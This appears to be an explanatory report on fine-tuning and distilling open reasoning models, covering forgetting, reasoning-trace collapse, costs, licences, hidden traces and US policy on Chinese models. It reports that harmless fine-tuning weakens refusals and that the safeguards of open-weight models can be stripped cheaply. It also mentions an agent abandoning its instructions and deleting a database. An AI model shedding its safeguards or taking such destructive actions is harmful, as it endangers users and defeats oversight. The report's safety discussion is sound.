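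*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers an explanation for why RL makes a model forget less than SFT does. Many different sets of weights can solve a new task equally well, but some change the model's original behavior much more than others. RL tends to find a set that changes it little, because it reinforces text the model already writes. SFT trains the model on text from another source, which may be very different from what the model would write. In the paper's experiments, how much a model forgot depended on how far its output probabilities on the new task had moved from those of the original model.

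Distillation does not always lower a model's MMLU-Pro score. In Hariri and colleagues' re-test, students trained on Bespoke-Stratos and OpenThinker data scored about the same as their starting model, while Sky-T1 lost almost eight points. Nobody has isolated the reason for this difference, so a company would need to test the abilities it cares about before and after training.

Instruction following is one of the abilities most often affected. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) added requirements to mathematics problems, such as a length limit or a particular format, and checked whether models followed them. Training on long distilled traces often made models worse at following the requirements, as did RL for reasoning, and the problem grew with the length of the output. Repeating the requirement at the end of the reasoning helped somewhat but lowered accuracy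 on the mathematics.

Thinking Machines measured a similar loss when it trained Qwen3-8B on a company's internal documents. It scored the model on questions about those documents and on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows formatting instructions.

| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
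| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41 | 83 |

Mixing in ordinary conversations prevented most of the damage, but the model learned less about the company. On-policy distillation, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, then restored most of what was still lost. A group that has kept a copy of a model's earlier version can therefore use it to repair the later one.

Factual errors are harder to attribute to reasoning training. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared models on factual questions and found that those trained with SFT and then RL generally invented fewer facts, while distillation alone tended to increase invention. Most reproductions stop after distillation. The paper also describes two typical failures, in which the model repeats the same flawed line of thought or gives an answer that doesn't match its reasoning.

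### Refusals and runaway answers

Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the data contains nothing harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained chat models on ordinary instruction datasets. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with almost none of their harmful test requests before this training and about 16% afterwards. Reproductions that start from an instruction-tuned model run the same risk, while those that start from a base model have no refusal training to weaken.

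One way to repair these models' safety is to train them on a small dataset of reasoning traces. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 examples in which a model reasons about a safety policy before responding. Training on it improved the safety scores of R1-Distill models by an average of 40% across four benchmarks and lowered their reasoning scores by an average of 1.1%. Including the reasoning seems to matter. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that training on refusals without reasoning made a model much safer but reduced its reasoning ability more than training on safety examples with traces did.

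These repairs help a company that runs the model itself, because nobody else can alter its copy. The company can also filter requests and answers outside the model. The repairs offer less protection once the weights are public. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that someone could remove the safeguards from a recent Chinese open-weight model for a few thousand dollars of computation.

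Endless output can make a service unusable. The French developer Mistral AI documented endless and repetitive answers in the 3-billion-parameter model in its Ministral 3 family. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiment, Olmo3-7B also failed to finish most of its GPQA answers after one epoch of training. A length cap stops the computation, but the user may then receive a partial solution with no final answer.

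A model sometimes keeps writing after it has finished a correct answer because of a mismatched setting. Different model families use different markers to end an answer, and a model may not stop if it was trained to use one marker while the serving software checks for another. Hugging Face warns people who use its training scripts to match the marker to the starting model's conversation format.

### When a company adds its own data

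Suppose a company fine-tunes a reasoning model on its own records, such as customers' questions and staff's answers, which contain no reasoning traces. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) studied the effects of this kind of training in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*. They trained four open reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions whose answers included a short explanation but no separate trace. The training ran for three epochs and updated a small set of added weights.

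The models were tested every 100 steps on 256 questions each from chemistry, GSM8K and EvalPlus, a programming test. A trace counted as valid if it was complete, non-empty and clearly separate from the answer. This is a low bar, since a valid trace can still be wrong.

The table gives the share of answers with a valid trace at the end of training. When an example has no trace, the developer can either leave out the reasoning block or include an empty one.

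| Model | Chemistry, no block | Chemistry, empty block | GSM8K, no block | GSM8K, empty block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 0 | not stated | 60 |
| Nemotron-7B | 0 | 0 | about 100 | about 100 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0 | 71 | 58 | 100 |
| Olmo-3-7B | about 60 | about 60 | 45 | 80 |

Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped reasoning entirely on chemistry questions, but their chemistry accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%, so a company that checked only the answers would have missed the loss of reasoning.

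The damage to Qwen3-8B appeared in mathematics, which it had not been trained on. Its GSM8K accuracy ended at 80%. Among the 60% of answers that still had a valid trace, 98% were correct, which accounts for about 59 of the 80 points. The other 40% of answers must have supplied the remaining 21 points, so only about 53% of them were correct. The model could still do the arithmetic when it wrote out its reasoning, but it did so less often. (The questions on which it skipped the trace may also have been harder, so the trace need not explain the whole difference.)

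The loss function explains how an empty block teaches a model to skip its reasoning. Because SFT counts every token of the example, it also rewards the student for closing the reasoning block immediately after opening it. The usual repair is loss masking, which leaves selected tokens out of the calculation:

$$
L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})
$$

Here *y* is the full response to question *q*, and *m*<sub>t</sub> is 1 for a token that counts and 0 for one that doesn't. If *m*<sub>t</sub> = 0 for the empty block, the student still learns from the company's answer but isn't trained to close the block immediately.

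Twist and colleagues compared two versions of masking with a more expensive fix, in which GPT-5-mini wrote traces for the chemistry examples. For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, all three methods kept rates of valid traces high in mathematics and programming and preserved many more valid traces in chemistry. Qwen3-8B reached 55% in chemistry with GPT-5-mini's traces and 44% to 47% with masking, whereas Nemotron-7B did best with one of the masking methods.

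The evidence for masking is weaker for the other two models. With an empty block and no masking, R1-Distill-Llama-8B kept valid traces on 71% of chemistry questions, compared with 62% or 54% with masking, depending on the version. Olmo-3-7B kept valid traces on 80% of GSM8K questions without masking and 69% or 53% with it. Masking looks effective for these models only when compared with leaving out the block, which is their default format. Olmo did worst with GPT-5-mini's traces, at 22% on GSM8K. Most of its incomplete traces there ended before the length limit, so a higher limit would not have completed them.

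Whether the collapse matters depends on the use. A company that needs only chemistry answers may be content with a model that gives them directly and cheaply, but the collapse defeats the purpose for a company that bought a reasoning model to handle varied problems or that reads the traces to check the model's work. Twist and colleagues recommend tracking the rate of valid traces alongside accuracy, which takes little effort because a program can do it.

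### What a long trace costs

Providers usually charge by the token, and a reasoning trace counts as output. Take an illustrative price of $1 per million output tokens and an answer of 300 tokens. If the model first writes a trace of 6,100 tokens, the average for mathematics in DeepSeek's training data, the bill for each question changes as follows:

| | Short answer | Trace and answer |
|---|---|---|
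| Output tokens | 300 | 6,400 |
| Cost per question | $0.0003 | $0.0064 |
| Cost of 80,000 questions a day | $24 | $512 |
| Cost per year | $8,760 | $186,880 |
| Waiting time at 100 tokens per second | 3 seconds | 64 seconds |

The extra cost is worthwhile if it prevents enough mistakes. For a price *p* per token, answer lengths *n* and success rates *s*, each additional correct answer costs

$$
\frac{p\,(n_{\text{long}} - n_{\text{short}})}{s_{\text{long}} - s_{\text{short}}}
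$$

If reasoning raises accuracy from 60% to 90%, each additional correct answer costs about two cents ($0.0061 divided by 0.30). Almost any mistake that reaches an employee costs more than that to fix. If accuracy rises only from 80% to 82%, each additional correct answer costs about 31 cents, and every user waits a minute.

A company can save most of the money by sending only difficult questions to the reasoning model, but it then needs a reliable way to recognize them in advance. If one question in ten needs a trace, the average output is 910 tokens and the daily bill falls from $512 to about $73. Companies that run a model on their own machines pay for hardware rather than tokens, but in this example a long trace still occupies that hardware about 21 times as long as the short answer.

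### Licences and terms of use

Anyone who deploys a reproduction depends on permissions from the maker of the starting model, the owners of the questions, the maker of the teacher model, and often the provider of another model that graded or sorted the data. A permissive license on the finished model doesn't remove any restrictions these parties have set.

Hugging Face's student is one of the simpler cases for licensing. Hugging Face released it under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. Alibaba had released the starting model under the same licence, and DeepSeek's terms for R1 expressly allow distillation. Other models and datasets carry more restrictions. Zhao and colleagues limit their 1.4 million examples to research. Alibaba released most sizes of Qwen2.5 under Apache 2.0 but licensed the 3-billion-parameter version, a common choice for experiments with small students, for research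 only. Meta permits commercial use of Llama 3.1 and 3.3, except by the very largest companies, and requires anyone who distributes a model built from them to begin its name with "Llama".

Commercial providers commonly forbid customers from using model outputs to train competing models. The original s1K dataset used traces from Gemini, and Google's terms for the Gemini service include such a ban. Muennighoff and colleagues' later version avoids that problem by using traces from R1. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, uses "adversarial distillation" to mean unauthorized copying and notes that it often breaks a developer's terms or licence. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes it from legitimate distillation, such as the training of the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 or the use of distillation tools that providers offer.

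OpenAI tightened its rules on November 20, 2026. Customers may not use its models or their outputs to build a substitute for those models, according to *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a report on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The ban covers writing training data or tasks, grading and ranking answers, and selecting data, even when people do this work for someone else.

Several of the projects above used OpenAI models to judge answers or select questions. These projects predate the new rules, and it is debatable whether a university's 7-billion-parameter model is a substitute for OpenAI's. A company with a commercial product has more reason to worry, but it could avoid the question by using an open-weight model for these tasks.

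### Hidden and visible traces

Open-weight models have become the usual teacher models for both practical and legal reasons. A group that downloads R1, QwQ-32B or GLM-4.7 can run it on its own machines and keep the full reasoning, whereas OpenAI shows customers only summaries of its models' reasoning.

In November 2026 OpenAI published evidence that this difference matters. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an experiment in which a model of its Astra class, its most capable, carried out programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student, one on the exact reasoning traces and the other on the summaries that customers see. It then gave both a light round of RL. 日本時事新聞 gives these scores on two tests of cybersecurity skill, with the largest allowance for reasoning, about 520,000 tokens:

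| Training | ExploitBench, summaries | ExploitBench, exact traces | SEC-bench Pro, summaries | SEC-bench Pro, exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 13.9 | 20.3 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SFT, then RL | 26.2 | 36.0 | 30.6 | 38.4 |

Training on exact traces gave better results than training on summaries in all four comparisons. But with a much smaller limit of about 16,000 tokens, the order reversed on ExploitBench after RL: the student trained on summaries scored 18.0%, and the student trained on exact traces scored 13.6%. A student that has learned to reason at length probably needs a larger token limit.

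RL made more difference than the type of trace. After RL, the student trained on summaries scored higher on both tests than the student trained on exact traces had scored before RL. Hiding the traces may therefore slow a competitor that can run RL, but will not stop it. The experiment does not show why exact traces help. They are longer than summaries, so the student that received them presumably trained on more text. A comparison with equal numbers of tokens would show whether their content matters too. OpenAI used a single starting model and plans to repeat the experiment with other students and training methods.

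OpenAI says it protects traces mainly because unauthorized copying violates its intellectual property and because a copied model can acquire dangerous skills without the original's safeguards. For example, a student model can learn from traces how to find weaknesses in software, a skill that helps both defenders and attackers, without learning when to refuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) makes the same safety argument. The results on weakened refusals partly support it, since even harmless fine-tuning can erode a model's safeguards. The argument is weaker for a student that learns only contest mathematics.

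Protection also has drawbacks for ordinary customers. In OpenAI's newer models, if an application changes an earlier part of a conversation, for example to replace old messages with a summary, the service discards the reasoning that followed. The model then has to think again, which takes time and money and can lower the quality of the answer. OpenAI recommends that developers add to the conversation without editing it, or shorten it with OpenAI's own tool.

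O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues for visible traces from an agent builder's viewpoint. Customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to find out what an agent did and why. A trace is not always a reliable account, but it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions, and someone who sees it can stop the agent before it, for instance, deletes a database.

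A summary of the reasoning trace may preserve some of this early warning, but the customer has to trust the provider to include the relevant detail. Users of open reproductions can instead read and store the whole trace, unless fine-tuning has made the model stop writing one.

### Chinese starting models

Most reproductions start from Alibaba's Qwen models and learn from Chinese teacher models, so American policy on Chinese AI could restrict their use. On November 20, 2026, after a seven-month investigation, the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report. The committees found that American companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and close to the best commercial systems. The chairmen add that the United States has no open-weight alternative that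 matches them on price and performance.

The companies that investigators questioned run these models on a large scale. Airbnb told investigators that customized Qwen models on American servers help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Another model at Airbnb summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimates that it could take six months to replace one that is part of a larger system. Neither company has paid the Chinese developers anything.

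The chairmen compare this with the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. They consider models harder to trace than equipment because anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. Reproductions are adapted and renamed in this way. Users cannot tell from the name "OpenThinkerAgent", for example, that the model began as Qwen3-32B, although its developers state this openly.

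The report's 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The chairmen also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product, and an American program to build open-weight models. If Congress adopted the proposed ban and applied it to derivatives, federal contractors could not use most of the reproductions described here, whatever their licences allow.

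The teacher models can also create legal risk. Zhipu, which developed OpenThinkerAgent's teacher, is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List. The list restricts exports to Zhipu but doesn't by itself forbid Americans to download its models, though a cautious legal department may still object. The chairmen also cite federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. If a teacher was trained on outputs collected this way, its developer's permissive licence would not settle any claim by the American company.

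Access to Chinese models could also become more restricted. Some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Groups that have already downloaded a model can keep using it, but they might not get its successor.

There is little evidence on whether a student model picks up a Chinese teacher's political censorship. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) tested this with 76 pairs of questions, each matching a topic sensitive in China with a similar neutral one. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 45 points higher for censorship on the sensitive questions. American models showed no more censorship after training on its outputs than before.

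This result is reassuring about teachers, but the researchers work for CTGT, a company that sells such models, and the training was meant to improve financial reasoning, which probably involved few sensitive topics. It also provides little evidence about reproductions that start from Chinese weights, which may already contain the censorship. A group that wants to avoid the issue can start from Olmo or OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, though it would have to retest its recipe on the new model.

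### Where these models are useful

A small reasoning model makes most sense for a narrow task whose results a company can check. Yu and colleagues at CTGT report that their trained version of gpt-oss-120b scored 83.6% on FinanceReasoning, a test of financial calculation, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 81.9% and cost 160 times as much per query. They also found that a student trained on its own outputs did as well as one taught by a stronger Chinese model. When self-training works, the company needs no outside teacher and avoids the questions about terms and censorship.

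Programming contests are another narrow task with automatic checks. Hugging Face reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's solutions to contest problems can outperform Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading commercial model of early 2025, on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The 32-billion-parameter version can outperform R1 itself. These models might do poorly as general assistants, but that would not matter to someone who needs many candidate programs and has tests to check them.

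Much useful work is less glamorous. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* gives the example of olmOCR, a specialized model that turns PDFs into clean text for training other models. A task like this needs consistency at low cost, and mistakes are fairly easy to spot.

Small models also suit organizations that can't send their data to an outside provider. Thinking Machines lists privacy and security among the reasons to run a small model locally, and notes that well-trained small models often beat larger general ones in their own field. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take 64 gigabytes, so they fit on one 80-gigabyte GPU with some memory left for the text being processed. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take 14 gigabytes. A hospital or law firm could run either model on a machine in its own building and keep the same version for as long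 as it wanted.
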